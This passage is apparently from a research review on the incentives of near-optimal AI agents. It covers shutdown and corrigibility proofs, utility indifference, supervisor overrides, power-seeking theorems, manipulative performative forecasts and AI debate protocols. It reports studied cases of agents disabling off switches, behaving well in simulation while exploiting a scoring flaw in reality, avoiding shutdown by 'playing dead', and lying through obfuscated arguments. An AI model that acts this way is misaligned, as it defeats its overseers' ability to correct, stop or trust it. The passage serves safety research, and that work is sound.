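| New program, original rule | 15 | 8.5% |
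| New program, repaired rule | 1 | 0.02% |
| Harvard mechanism | 107 | 23.5% |

These figures are for a student who knows everyone else's preferences but not the random draws. When students knew only the general pattern of preferences, 11 could still gain by lying under the original rule, and none could under the repaired rule.

Under the original rule, the program can use a trick with students' budgets to avoid overfilling a course. For example, Alice and Bob both want the last place on a computer science course. Alice also wants to do independent research, which is free and has unlimited places, and she values it more than the course. If Bob misses the course, he will take a cheap economics course that is already full. The program avoids this by giving Bob a slightly larger budget than Alice, even if she ranks above him. The rule allows this because Alice prefers her research to Bob's place.

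If Alice claims to value research less than computer science, she appears to envy Bob. The rule then stops the program from favouring him when she ranks higher, which improves her chance of getting the place. She keeps her research either way, so she loses nothing by lying.

With the repair, the program tests for envy by checking whether Alice would prefer Bob's courses together with any free ones. Because she prefers computer science and research to research alone, an honest report is enough to protect her, and she no longer needs to lie.

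Budish and colleagues had worked on the project for over a year without predicting this trick, and they understood it only after the search found it. The search considered only simple changes, so other tricks may remain.

By 2023, a variant of the new program was in commercial use at Cognomos, a company of which Budish and his co-author Abraham Othman are founding directors. The paper has no data on how students reported their preferences under it.

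Even complete records of those reports would be weak evidence of honesty. A student who had discovered Alice's trick would appear to care little about research. If researchers took her report as her true preferences, they would start their search from a lie that already worked. They might find no better report and count her as a student with no reason to lie.

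## Proofs about the incentives of near-optimal AI agents

Unlike an auctioneer, who doesn't know what the bidders value, an AI developer writes the agent's objective. Researchers can therefore take the objective as given and prove how an agent that maximises it would behave. Most of these proofs assume an exact optimum, which training rarely reaches. Some extend to near-optimal agents, whose expected score is within a stated ε of the maximum. How badly such an agent can behave depends on how much the bad behaviour would lower its expected score.

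### Reading incentives from a diagram

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what and which facts the agent observes before it decides. In one example, a university predicts applicants' grades. An applicant's race affects which high school they attended, the school affects their education, and their education affects their university grade. Gender affects none of these. The predictor sees each applicant's high school and gender, and scores well if its prediction is accurate.

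The test for a response incentive, which exists when every optimal policy responds to a variable, has two steps:

1. Delete the arrow from any observation that can't improve the decision once the agent has its other observations.
2. Look for a remaining path of arrows from the variable to the decision.

A response incentive is possible if and only if a path remains, and whether it then arises depends on the quantities in the problem. In the grade example, the first step deletes gender's arrow because gender carries no information about grades, but race keeps its path through the school. Optimal predictors may therefore treat applicants differently because of race, even though they never see it. Hiding the school from the predictor removes the path.

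An instrumental control incentive concerns what the agent could gain by influencing a variable. The test for one is whether a path runs from the decision through the variable to the score. The post recommender described earlier has such a path through users' opinions. The grade predictor has no such path through applicants or schools, because its predictions don't affect them.

Everitt and colleagues note that designers may want a response incentive on a shutdown button, so that the agent shuts down when asked. A response incentive alone isn't enough, since it guarantees only that pressing the button changes the agent's behaviour, not that the agent shuts down. Designers would also want to avoid an instrumental control incentive on the button, which would mean the agent could gain by influencing whether anyone presses it.

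Both definitions refer to all optimal policies, so they don't directly cover an agent that is only nearly optimal. Suppose half the applicants come from a school where the average grade is 70, and half from one where it is 60. The predictor loses points equal to its squared error, so the best prediction is the school's average. A predictor that adds 1 to this for men and subtracts 1 for women loses only 1 more point on average than an optimal one. But it predicts a grade 2 higher for men than for equally good women from the same school, which no optimal predictor would do.

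Ignoring the school would lose much more, 25 points, because the predictor would have to give everyone 65. Any predictor within 1 point of the optimum must still put the first school at least 8 grades ahead on average. A small error in optimisation therefore leaves the unwanted response to race in place but may end the equal treatment of men and women.

### Margins and rare situations

The relevant quantity is the margin, the amount by which the desired action outscores the best undesired one. Suppose an agent makes a single decision and the safe action has a margin of Δ. If the agent acts unsafely with probability q, it loses at least qΔ on average. An agent within ε of the optimum can't lose more than ε, so

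probability of acting unsafely ≤ ε/Δ.

With ε at 0.01 and a margin of 0.5, the limit on the probability is 2%. With a margin of 0.001, the formula gives 10, which is no limit because a probability can't exceed 1. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't tighten the limit, because the agent's shortfall and the margin both grow tenfold.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves a bound of this kind for an agent that a human can switch off. The agent's score is a weighted sum of five parts, which reward it for waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The weights fall steeply enough that success at the task can't make up for a safety failure. The probability that the agent acts without approval, shuts itself off, lies or does something irreversible is then at most

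(ε₁ + 4ε₂) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃),

where ε₁ is the agent's shortfall from the best policy, ε₂ is the largest error in its learned version of the score, and the three Δs are safety margins. If each margin is at least 0.5 and the first bracket is 0.01, the limit is 6%. But ε₂ has to cover every possible course of events, including those that never occurred in training, so a low average error isn't enough.

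Nayebi extends the result to several rounds, provided each margin exceeds 2Bγ/(1 − γ). The discount factor γ is the weight the agent puts on a reward one round later, and B is the sum of the four safety weights plus the largest possible contribution from the task. This condition is very restrictive. The smallest margin is at most the fourth safety weight, while B is more than four times that weight because the first three are larger, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. Such an agent values a reward three rounds away at less than 1/729 of an immediate one. Steeper safety weights don't relax the limit on γ, because they also raise B.

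One round's margin has to outweigh everything the agent could gain or lose later. This is difficult to ensure for an agent that plans far ahead, because small advantages in many future rounds can add up to more than the penalty for one unsafe act now.

A further problem arises when ε is an average over training. The following bound is a simple derivation rather than a published theorem. Suppose a situation made up a share ρ of training, and the agent's loss there is L. That situation alone adds ρL to the average loss, so

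L ≤ ε/ρ, and probability of acting unsafely there ≤ ε/(ρΔ).

If people pressed the shutdown button in one training episode out of 1,000, an ε of 0.01 would allow an average loss of 10 in those episodes. If scores run from 0 to 1, the agent could fail completely in all of them. Keeping the probability of unsafe behaviour in those episodes to 2% with a margin of 0.5 would require an ε of 0.00001. The mouse that always runs to the corner is another example, with ρ at 1%. If a situation never occurs in training, ρ is zero and a bound on average loss does not limit unsafe behaviour in that situation.

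### Shutdown and exact indifference

Some proposals for safe shutdown deliberately set the margin to zero. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) lists conditions that Nate Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015 for an agent with a shutdown button. The objective should make the agent shut down when someone presses the button, but give it no incentive to prevent or cause the press.

These last two conditions conflict unless the agent does equally well whether it shuts down or continues. The agent gains by blocking the button if it would do worse by shutting down, and by pressing the button if it would do better. Stuart Armstrong's "utility indifference" (2010) makes the two outcomes equally good for the agent. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes it as giving an agent that shuts down the reward it would have expected if it had continued.

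Suppose an agent expects 10 points from continuing and receives 10 for shutting down. Blocking the shutdown button, leaving it alone and pressing it then all earn 10. The margin is zero, so the bound ε/Δ gives no protection, and even an exact optimiser might do any of the three. The shutdown reward also has to be exactly 10, because at 9.9 the agent gains by blocking the button and at 10.1 it gains by pressing it.

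Tampering usually takes some effort, which breaks the tie. If blocking the button lowers the agent's score by 0.05 points, an exact optimiser leaves it alone. An agent within 0.01 points of the optimum might still block it up to 20% of the time, and one within 0.05 might always block it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* adds that the timing of the compensation matters. If the agent is compensated only for the reward it would expect from the moment it reaches the button, it may gain by taking a route that avoids the button.

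*Human Control* (2023) proves that utility indifference leads to a weak form of obedience to shutdown instructions, under several conditions. One is that every policy that is optimal when the human lets the agent continue leaves the human vigilant, meaning that they will give the shutdown instruction when shutdown is better. Another is that shutdown remains possible whatever the agent did earlier, including for any other agents it has built. The first condition again refers to exactly optimal policies. The second can fail because an indifferent agent has no reason to prepare for a shutdown instruction, so it may build other agents that don't obey one.

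Nayebi avoids the tie by rewarding the agent for waiting for approval, whichever answer the human gives. Deferring then has a positive margin over not deferring, at least in a single round, and the reward for waiting gives the agent no reason to seek a particular answer.

Shutdown can also depend on small details of the environment. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) studies agents that are within ε of the optimum in every reachable state. This condition is much stronger than being within ε on average, and it rules out the problem of rare situations by assumption. Suppose every such agent shuts down within 20 steps on average. Then, in any sufficiently similar environment, every agent within ε/2 of the optimum shuts down within 21 steps, provided that no other state closely resembles shutdown.

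Without that last condition, the guarantee can fail completely. Gunter and colleagues construct an environment with a "playing dead" state, in which the agent earns almost nothing but has a small chance of escaping at each step. By their measure, the new environment is almost identical to the old one, yet nearly optimal agents never shut down in it, because the construction replaces every route to real shutdown with a route to the "playing dead" state. If both were available, the two states would have almost equal value, and an agent within ε of the optimum could choose either.

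Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that "sufficiently similar" may mean too similar to be useful, and that an agent that eventually shuts down may resist for a while first. Their theorem also assumes that the analyst knows the reward function for which the agent is nearly optimal. Researchers would need experiments to find out whether training produces such an agent.

### When a supervisor overrides the agent

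*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes another way to make an agent accept shutdown, which is to build it to act as if it will never be shut down. Some ordinary learning algorithms already have a similar effect. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analyse agents whose supervisor sometimes replaces their chosen action with another.

Suppose a corridor leads to a reward of 10, but halfway along it a supervisor stops the agent half the time, leaving it with nothing. Q-learning, the algorithm from the auction simulations, values entering the corridor by the best action available further along. That action is to keep walking, which is worth 10 whenever the supervisor allows it. The agent therefore sees no benefit in a detour to disable the supervisor's off switch. Sarsa, a related algorithm, has two versions here:

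- "Virtual Sarsa" uses the next action the agent would have chosen, so it also values the corridor at 10.
- "Empirical Sarsa" uses the next action that actually happens, so it values the corridor at 5 and may find the detour worthwhile.

Evolution strategies, a fourth method, compare whole policies by the total reward they earn, so they favour a policy that gets around the supervisor if it earns more.

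Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best if nobody ever overrode the agent. They tested these and two other methods in a small game where the agent chooses to do a task in a simulation or in reality. Doing the task properly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the scoring earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent chooses reality, the supervisor first checks whether it would exploit the flaw in the simulation. If it would, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3.

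| Algorithm | Where it chooses to work | In the simulation | In reality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Does the task | Exploits | 3 |

Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. Only evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which is to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low reward, because both reveal the flaw to the supervisor.

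In a second test, an agent could disable its off switch on the way to a goal. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to disable it, while Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa didn't. In a third test, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves then became random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank it because they ignored the effect on their later actions, which is also why they left the off switch alone.

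Q-learning is safer here because it finds the exact optimum for a world without overrides, which happens to be the policy the supervisor prefers, and not because it optimises poorly. That policy is far from optimal in the real environment, so knowing only that an agent is close to the optimum wouldn't reveal whether it resists overrides. Whether it resists also depends on the algorithm and on how designers record an intervention. If the agent experiences the intervention as a change in the environment rather than a replaced action, Q-learning takes it into account.

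The convergence proofs apply to agents that store a separate value for every action in every state and try every such combination infinitely often. A large neural network does neither. An override can also prevent an agent from ever trying some actions.

### Power-seeking without optimality

An agent that only approximately optimises can lose a guarantee of good behaviour but keep an unwanted incentive. For example, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) shows that optimal agents have an incentive to stay alive and keep their options open, and Turner and Tadepalli extend this result to agents that are far from optimal.

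They illustrate it with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man turns left, a ghost kills him. If he turns right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have scores of 10, 5 and 0, in some order. There are six ways to assign these scores, and the table shows how many make each result more likely under four methods of choosing.

| Method of choosing | Fruit more likely | Equally likely | Death more likely |
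|---|---|---|---|
| Take the highest score | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Take the lowest score | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Choose at random, strongly favouring high scores | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Choose at random among scores of 3 or more | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Fruit does better than death under every method because two of the outcomes are fruit and only one is death. If an agent would choose death under some assignment of scores, swapping death's score with the cherry's makes it choose the cherry, and swapping it with the apple's makes it choose the apple. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure "retargetable" if such changes can redirect it. They prove more generally that if each goal that leads to one result can be turned into n different goals that lead to another, at least n times as many of the possible rearrangements favour the second result.

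The theorem also covers an agent that chooses the best of a few random options, and one that chooses at random from the top 10%. So optimising less hard, which some researchers have proposed as a safeguard, doesn't by itself remove the tendency.

However, an agent can be too weak to be retargetable. In the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an early learning algorithm called DQN never finds its way out of the first room, so no change to the rewards can make it leave. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms will find a sword. If it stays in the first room because the key there is worth more than the sword, swapping their values makes it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, because developers want methods that can teach many different tasks.

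These theorems count possible goals and don't give the probability that an agent will have a particular goal. Developers don't choose objectives at random, and a carefully chosen goal may be one of the exceptions. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* narrows the count to goals that fit the agent's training rewards. Under its simplifying assumptions, at least n/(n + 1) of these goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown in a new situation, where n is the number of states it could reach and keep revisiting instead of shutting down. With nine such states, that is at least 90%. This share is also the probability that the agent will avoid shutdown if training picks among those goals at random, as the paper assumes, but not otherwise.

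A proof that agents avoid shutdown also doesn't establish that they would endanger people. Pac-Man, for example, avoids the ghost without taking anything from anyone. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* conjectures that optimal agents would often gather resources at others' expense, but acknowledges that nobody yet understands formally when they would disempower others. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that the argument would establish a catastrophe only if agents saw completely disempowering humanity as necessary to prevent their shutdown.

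### What an agent must know to perform well

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that if an agent performs well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment, an observer can reconstruct a causal model of that environment from the agent's choices alone. This result weakens gradually as the agent moves away from the optimum.

The proof relies on finding the points at which the agent switches decisions. Suppose a doctor must treat everyone in a ward or no one, and scores 1 for each patient handled correctly. An observer doesn't know how common the disease normally is, but knows what share of patients an outbreak infects at random and sees how the doctor's decision depends on that share. An optimal doctor starts treating everyone when half the ward is ill. If this happens when the outbreak has infected 37.5% of patients, then 20% of the others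 must be ill already, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5.

If the doctor's expected score can be up to 0.04 below the best possible, the switch might come between 35% and 40%. The observer would then estimate the normal rate of disease at between 17% and 23%. A smaller shortfall would narrow this range roughly in proportion. Richens and Everitt prove that this relationship holds in general when the shortfall is small. The observer can also work out which variables affect which by applying many different changes, although weak causal links may be impossible to detect. Simulations of 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables, showed how the errors depend on the agent's shortfall.

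The theorem requires the agent to perform well under every possible mixture of certain changes to every variable in the environment, not just on average across them. As with the rare situations above, good average performance in training wouldn't establish this. The theorem also requires that the agent's decision not affect any other variable that matters to its score. This covers prediction and diagnosis but excludes agents that act over many steps, such as those in the shutdown theorems. Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended to such agents but don't prove it.

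The result also excludes a few exceptional environments in which a variable never affects the best decision, so the agent's choices carry no information about it. And it shows only that the agent's choices, taken together, contain the same information as a causal model, not that the agent stores one in any recognisable form.

Richens and Everitt also prove that a good causal model is enough to find nearly optimal policies for objectives other than the one the agent was trained on, as long as the environment is the same. An agent that knows almost exactly how the disease spreads could therefore use that knowledge for a goal nobody intended.

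## Proofs about honest forecasts and debate under imperfect optimisation

A near-optimal agent can stay safe if the safe action scores better than the best unsafe one by a wide margin. A forecaster has no such margin, because it can report any probability, and reports close to the honest one score almost as well. The faster its expected score falls as its report moves away from its belief, the less a near-optimal forecaster can misreport.

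### Errors that cost a forecaster little

The Brier score, a common proper scoring rule, penalises a forecast by its squared error, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the forecaster believes the chance is q and reports p, its expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't change the last term, so misreporting costs it exactly (p − q)². A forecaster within ε of the best expected score can therefore be wrong by up to √ε. A shortfall of 0.01 allows an error of 0.1, and halving that error requires a shortfall four times smaller. (Some authors add up the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles every shortfall.)

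An error of 0.1 hardly matters when deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but a much smaller error can matter when the stakes are higher. Suppose a forecaster believes that a dam has a 1% chance of failing but reports 0.01%. If a failure would cost $1bn, a $1m repair is worth making at the first probability but not at the second. The false report worsens the forecaster's expected Brier score by only about 0.0001.

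The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Misreporting then costs

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

in units called nats. For the dam, this is about 0.036. The two scores use different units, so it helps to compare the dam with a more ordinary mistake.

| Belief | Report | Cost in Brier score | Cost in logarithmic score |
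|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.036 |
| 1% | 0% | 0.0001 | Infinite |

Under the Brier score, the penalty for the error about the dam is a hundredth of the penalty for reporting 40% instead of 50%. Under the logarithmic score, it is nearly twice the penalty for reporting 40% instead of 50%. Training that stops once the remaining gains are small is more likely to leave the error about the dam uncorrected under the Brier score. The logarithmic score is therefore usually the better choice when rare events matter. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, also points out the difference in the last row, where a report of zero for something possible has an infinitely bad expected logarithmic score. A designer can avoid infinite penalties by setting a minimum report, but it has to be below the smallest probability that matters.

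Even the logarithmic score barely penalises understating the chance of a very rare event. If the true chance is one in a million, reporting a hundredth of it lowers the expected score by less than 0.000004 nats. Neither rule can make up for missing data. Among 100 independent dams that each have a 1% chance of failing, there is a 37% chance that none fails, and the report of 0.01% then scores better than the honest report of 1% under both rules.

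### Forecasts that change what they predict

Proper scoring rules reward honesty on the assumption that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. The assumption fails for published forecasts of inflation or crime, because people react to them.

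Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly on the basis of the forecast p, so the real chance of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Three forecasts (10%, 60% and 90%) are self-fulfilling, meaning they are accurate once readers have reacted to them. Oesterheld and colleagues count only self-fulfilling forecasts as honest, but none of the three has the best expected Brier score.

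| Forecast | Real chance of a run | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

An exact optimiser announces that a run is certain, which makes one very likely, although it could have given an accurate forecast of 10%. Under the logarithmic score it would report about 97%, closer to the resulting chance of 94%, but it would still cause the run.

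Because the outcome is uncertain, even an honest forecaster has an expected Brier penalty of q(1 − q), where q is the outcome's probability. This penalty is highest at 50% and zero when the outcome is certain, so a forecaster that can influence the outcome gains by making it more predictable. Changing the scoring rule doesn't remove the problem, because every strictly proper rule gives honest forecasters a higher score, on average, for more extreme probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any such rule, there are cases with a single self-fulfilling forecast in which some other forecast scores better. If the way people react varies smoothly and at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-fulfilling, unless it rules out some outcome completely.

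They also limit the error. Suppose the real chance changes by at most s percentage points for each point of change in the forecast. Under the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast is wrong by at most s times its distance from 50%. If s is 0.2, the error can't exceed 10 points.

These bounds are for exact optimisers. To see how a near-optimal one might do, suppose the only self-fulfilling forecast is 70% and s is 0.2 throughout. The best-scoring forecast is then about 77%, which produces a real chance of 71%. A forecaster within 0.01 of the best score could report anything from 64% to 90%. It might happen to report 70%, but its forecast could also be 16 points away from the real chance, compared with 10 points if the forecast had no influence. Influence moves the best-scoring forecast away from the truth and also makes the score fall more slowly on either side of it.

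For yes-or-no forecasts, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a designer who knows a limit on s can make an exact optimiser's error as small as desired. Their rule raises the stakes exponentially with the reported probability. If s is at most 0.5 and the designer wants errors below one percentage point, a small misreport is penalised about 4,000 times as heavily when the real chance is near 67% as when it is near 50%. They prove that any rule with this kind of accuracy has exponentially varying stakes, and warn that a model trained on such a rule may forecast much worse where the stakes are low. A rule that makes exact optimisers almost honest may therefore work badly for trained ones.

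With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and the smallest achievable limit on the error grows at least in proportion to the forecaster's influence when that influence is small. Oesterheld and colleagues tested 948 random cases with five outcomes. The forecast with the best quadratic score (equivalent to the Brier score) was on average 0.10 from the real probabilities, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of five numbers. Their bound based on influence alone exceeded the actual distance by 0.40 on average.

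Some learning methods avoid the problem because they don't search for the best-scoring forecast. They treat the latest real chance as fixed, move the forecast towards it, and repeat. In the 70% example, a first forecast of 90% produces a real chance of 74%. Forecasting 74% then produces 70.8%, and the process converges on 70%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove similar results for gradient descent under suitable conditions, for learners with little learning regret, and for prediction markets in which each trader is small. Such a method doesn't select among self-fulfilling forecasts by their scores. In the bank example, it ends at 10% if it starts below 60% and at 90% if it starts above.

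This resembles the earlier case of Q-learning, which did not interfere with its off switch because it ignored the effect of overrides. Hudson lists ways a trained model might still come to exploit its influence. The model might search through possible forecasts for the one with the highest expected score, or developers might keep whichever of several models scores best in use. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also finds that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that do not, in a model that includes audits.

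### Two forecasters who compete

A forecast affects the outcome through the decision-maker's choice of action. If the decision-maker asks for a separate forecast for each action it might take, no forecast affects the outcome it predicts in this way. But the forecaster can still gain by steering the choice.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed this in 2010 with an example like the following. One treatment cures 50% of patients and another cures 25%. A patient chooses the treatment with the better forecast, and the forecaster receives the logarithmic score for that treatment. If the forecaster is honest, the patient chooses the first treatment and the forecaster's expected score is −0.69. If the forecaster claims that the first treatment cures only 20%, the patient chooses the second, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56. They proved that if the patient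 always chooses the treatment with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this.

Hudson solves this by asking two forecasters and giving each its own score minus the other's. The patient believes the more favourable forecast for each treatment. If both forecasters claim that the first treatment cures 20%, the patient chooses the second and both get zero. But if one switches to the honest 50%, the patient chooses the first treatment, and the honest forecaster's expected score is 0.22 higher than its rival's. Making the outcome more predictable no longer helps a forecaster, because it raises both scores equally.

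Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the best action and the forecasts for that action are honest. Among scoring rules that treat outcomes, actions and forecasters alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. The theorem assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities and take every chance to raise their scores.

The second assumption can be relaxed in the example. Both forecasters have to put the first treatment below 25% to steer the patient to the second. If their forecasts for the second are honest, either could then gain at least 0.14 by being honest about the first as well, so the lie can persist only if both miss gains that large. If the treatments cured 50% and 49% of patients, missing a gain of 0.0002 would be enough, but the patient would lose very little. Hudson similarly notes that small errors in the forecasts lead at worst to a nearly optimal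 action. That isn't true of every decision rule. One variant chooses an action on which the forecasters disagree, which makes honesty strictly best for all actions, but any slight error then makes the choice essentially random.

Hudson tests whether training reaches the honest equilibrium, using small neural networks with eight possible actions and eight outcomes, but doesn't prove that it does. Training deliberately rewarded the networks for influencing the decision. Networks trained alone became very accurate about the actions they steered the decision-maker towards but less accurate overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Networks trained on the zero-sum score became more accurate about all actions, and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

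In a second test, Hudson retrained networks that had already learned to manipulate. The zero-sum score reduced manipulation faster and further than removing the reward for it, as long as the two competing forecasts differed slightly. It had no advantage when a network competed against an identical copy of its own forecast. These results come from an artificial environment, and Hudson suggests testing on real data as a next step.

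### Debate between unlimited players

Forecasts can be scored once the outcome is known. For a question such as whether a large piece of software is correct, there may be no outcome to check, and a person may be unable to judge the answer directly. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue opposite sides in a zero-sum game, with a human deciding which gave the most true and useful information.

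A debate can narrow a question until the judge can answer it. Suppose one system writes a program, and its opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first system defends the function step by step, and the opponent disputes a step that calls a software library. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library is installed, which the judge can check without understanding the program.

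Irving and colleagues compare debate to a problem in complexity theory. A judge working alone with limited time can settle questions whose answers have a short proof. If two debaters play optimally, the same judge can settle any question in the class PSPACE, which covers everything a computer could work out with a moderate amount of memory, even if it took an astronomical amount of time. The result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, and it doesn't establish that training produces optimal play.

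Real debaters have limits that a dishonest debater can exploit. *Debate Update*, BlueDot Narrated's audio edition of a 2020 post by Beth Barnes, reports an obfuscated-argument problem in tests with human debaters, where a dishonest player could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

For example, suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows both players that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method can find them in a reasonable time. Alice divides the possible smaller factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false but not which one. He picks a range, Alice divides it into ten again, and so on. After 20 rounds, the chance that his range contains the factor is one in 10²⁰. With unlimited computing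 power, Bob would find the factor and win, so optimal play favours the truth, but realistic play favours Alice's false claim.

### Debate between limited players

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of computation, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The judge answers only a fixed number of questions, however long the computation is. For a long legal contract, this could mean showing a human rater only a few sentences.

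The guarantee is strong because it holds whatever strategy the opponent uses. If human judgements vary at random, the honest side no longer always wins, but it keeps a fixed advantage, and repeating the debate makes its victory as likely as desired. However, the debaters must be able to write out a complete argument that a person could in principle have checked line by line. This requirement rules out obfuscation, but it also removes the ability to zoom in on only part of an argument. The proof also assumes that the honest debater carries out its prescribed strategy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose training debaters by self-play, but the theorem doesn't show that self-play would produce that strategy.

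Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, returned to arguments that examine a claim in progressively finer detail. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She earns more the further off his estimate is, compared first with his own later estimates and finally with a human judgement.

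In the prime number example, Bob can say that each of the ten ranges has a 10% chance of containing a factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't find Bob's largest error and exploit it. She will probably choose a range without a factor, where his estimate is off by only 10 points. Another round of the same strategy leaves him off by one point.

The drawback is that Bob can defeat a correct but delicate argument by expressing a little doubt about every part of it, so honest arguments have to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most x of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρx of being wrong. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 studies support it. If 66 do, at least 17 must be flawed to overturn the majority, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 do, a single flaw is enough, so ρ is 50. With a 1% chance of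 a flaw in each study, the conclusion could be wrong about 4% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second.

Stability is necessary only for honest arguments to succeed. If Alice's argument is false and unstable, a good enough Bob can still beat her on average. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three of the co-authors later found and corrected the error.

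The corrected theorem states how much imperfection it tolerates. In a debate with d rounds, Alice answers fewer than a share 5ε of questions wrongly if three conditions hold:

- Alice and Bob each play within ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of their best strategies.
- Some strategy available to Alice answers the question and all its subclaims correctly, except on a share ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of questions.
- The arguments are ρ-stable, with the same share of exceptions.

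With ρ at 4, five rounds and ε at 1%, fewer than 5% of answers are wrong. But the permitted shortfall is 0.01/4,096, or about 0.0000024, in a game whose payoffs run from −1 to 1. An honest Alice may earn as little as 1/4,096, so she has little to lose by lying and could lie often with only a tiny shortfall.

The equilibrium is also weaker than in doubly-efficient debate. It is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then finds his best reply. The proof shows that a limited multiple of Alice's computing is enough for Bob. The multiple grows as 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims per round, so ten subclaims contribute a factor of about a billion. In the example, the strict limit on the permitted shortfall contributes another factor of about 170 billion.

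The proof also does not provide a way to train Bob. It constructs his strategy by gradient descent, but nobody can run this procedure because each step requires the right answers. The proof establishes only that a good enough Bob exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he stays close to his best reply. They add that Alice's average payoff would show whether training had succeeded. But a dishonest Alice could also earn a high payoff against a badly trained Bob, so this check has the same weakness as the searches for profitable lies in learned auctions.

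### Honesty as a dominant strategy

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026), Li, Xun and colleagues removed the dependence on Alice's strategy for the same kinds of problem. Alice states which subclaims are true. Bob can either show that her argument is too unstable, in which case she loses, or pick a subclaim at random for the next round. If she claims that 66 of 99 studies support her when fewer than half do, at least 17 of those 66 subclaims must be lies, so a random pick among them finds a lie at least a quarter of the time. For other ways of combining subclaims, Li and colleagues show how to calculate the probability of picking each one so that Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of finding a lie.

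Honesty is now a dominant strategy for both players, and the guarantee holds for each question instead of on average. Bob also doesn't need to know which subclaim is false. With a simple rule such as a majority vote, an ordinary program could play his part, so only Alice would need training.

Over five rounds with ρ at 4, Bob's chance of ending on a false subclaim may be as low as 1/4⁵, or 1 in 1,024. If developers score Alice on single debates, lying may lower her chance of winning by only about 0.001, so a slightly imperfect Alice could lie all the time. Repeating the debate about 4,700 times and counting any exposed lie as a defeat would catch a false claim 99% of the time. An Alice within 0.01 of the best achievable chance of winning would then have to be honest about 99% of the time. Tolerating an imperfect Alice in this way takes more computing and human judgements, but checking every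 subclaim would take nearly ten billion judgements. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it uses human judgement only as a source of answers and assumes nothing about how those answers are related. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops an alternative with a single prover and no opponent.

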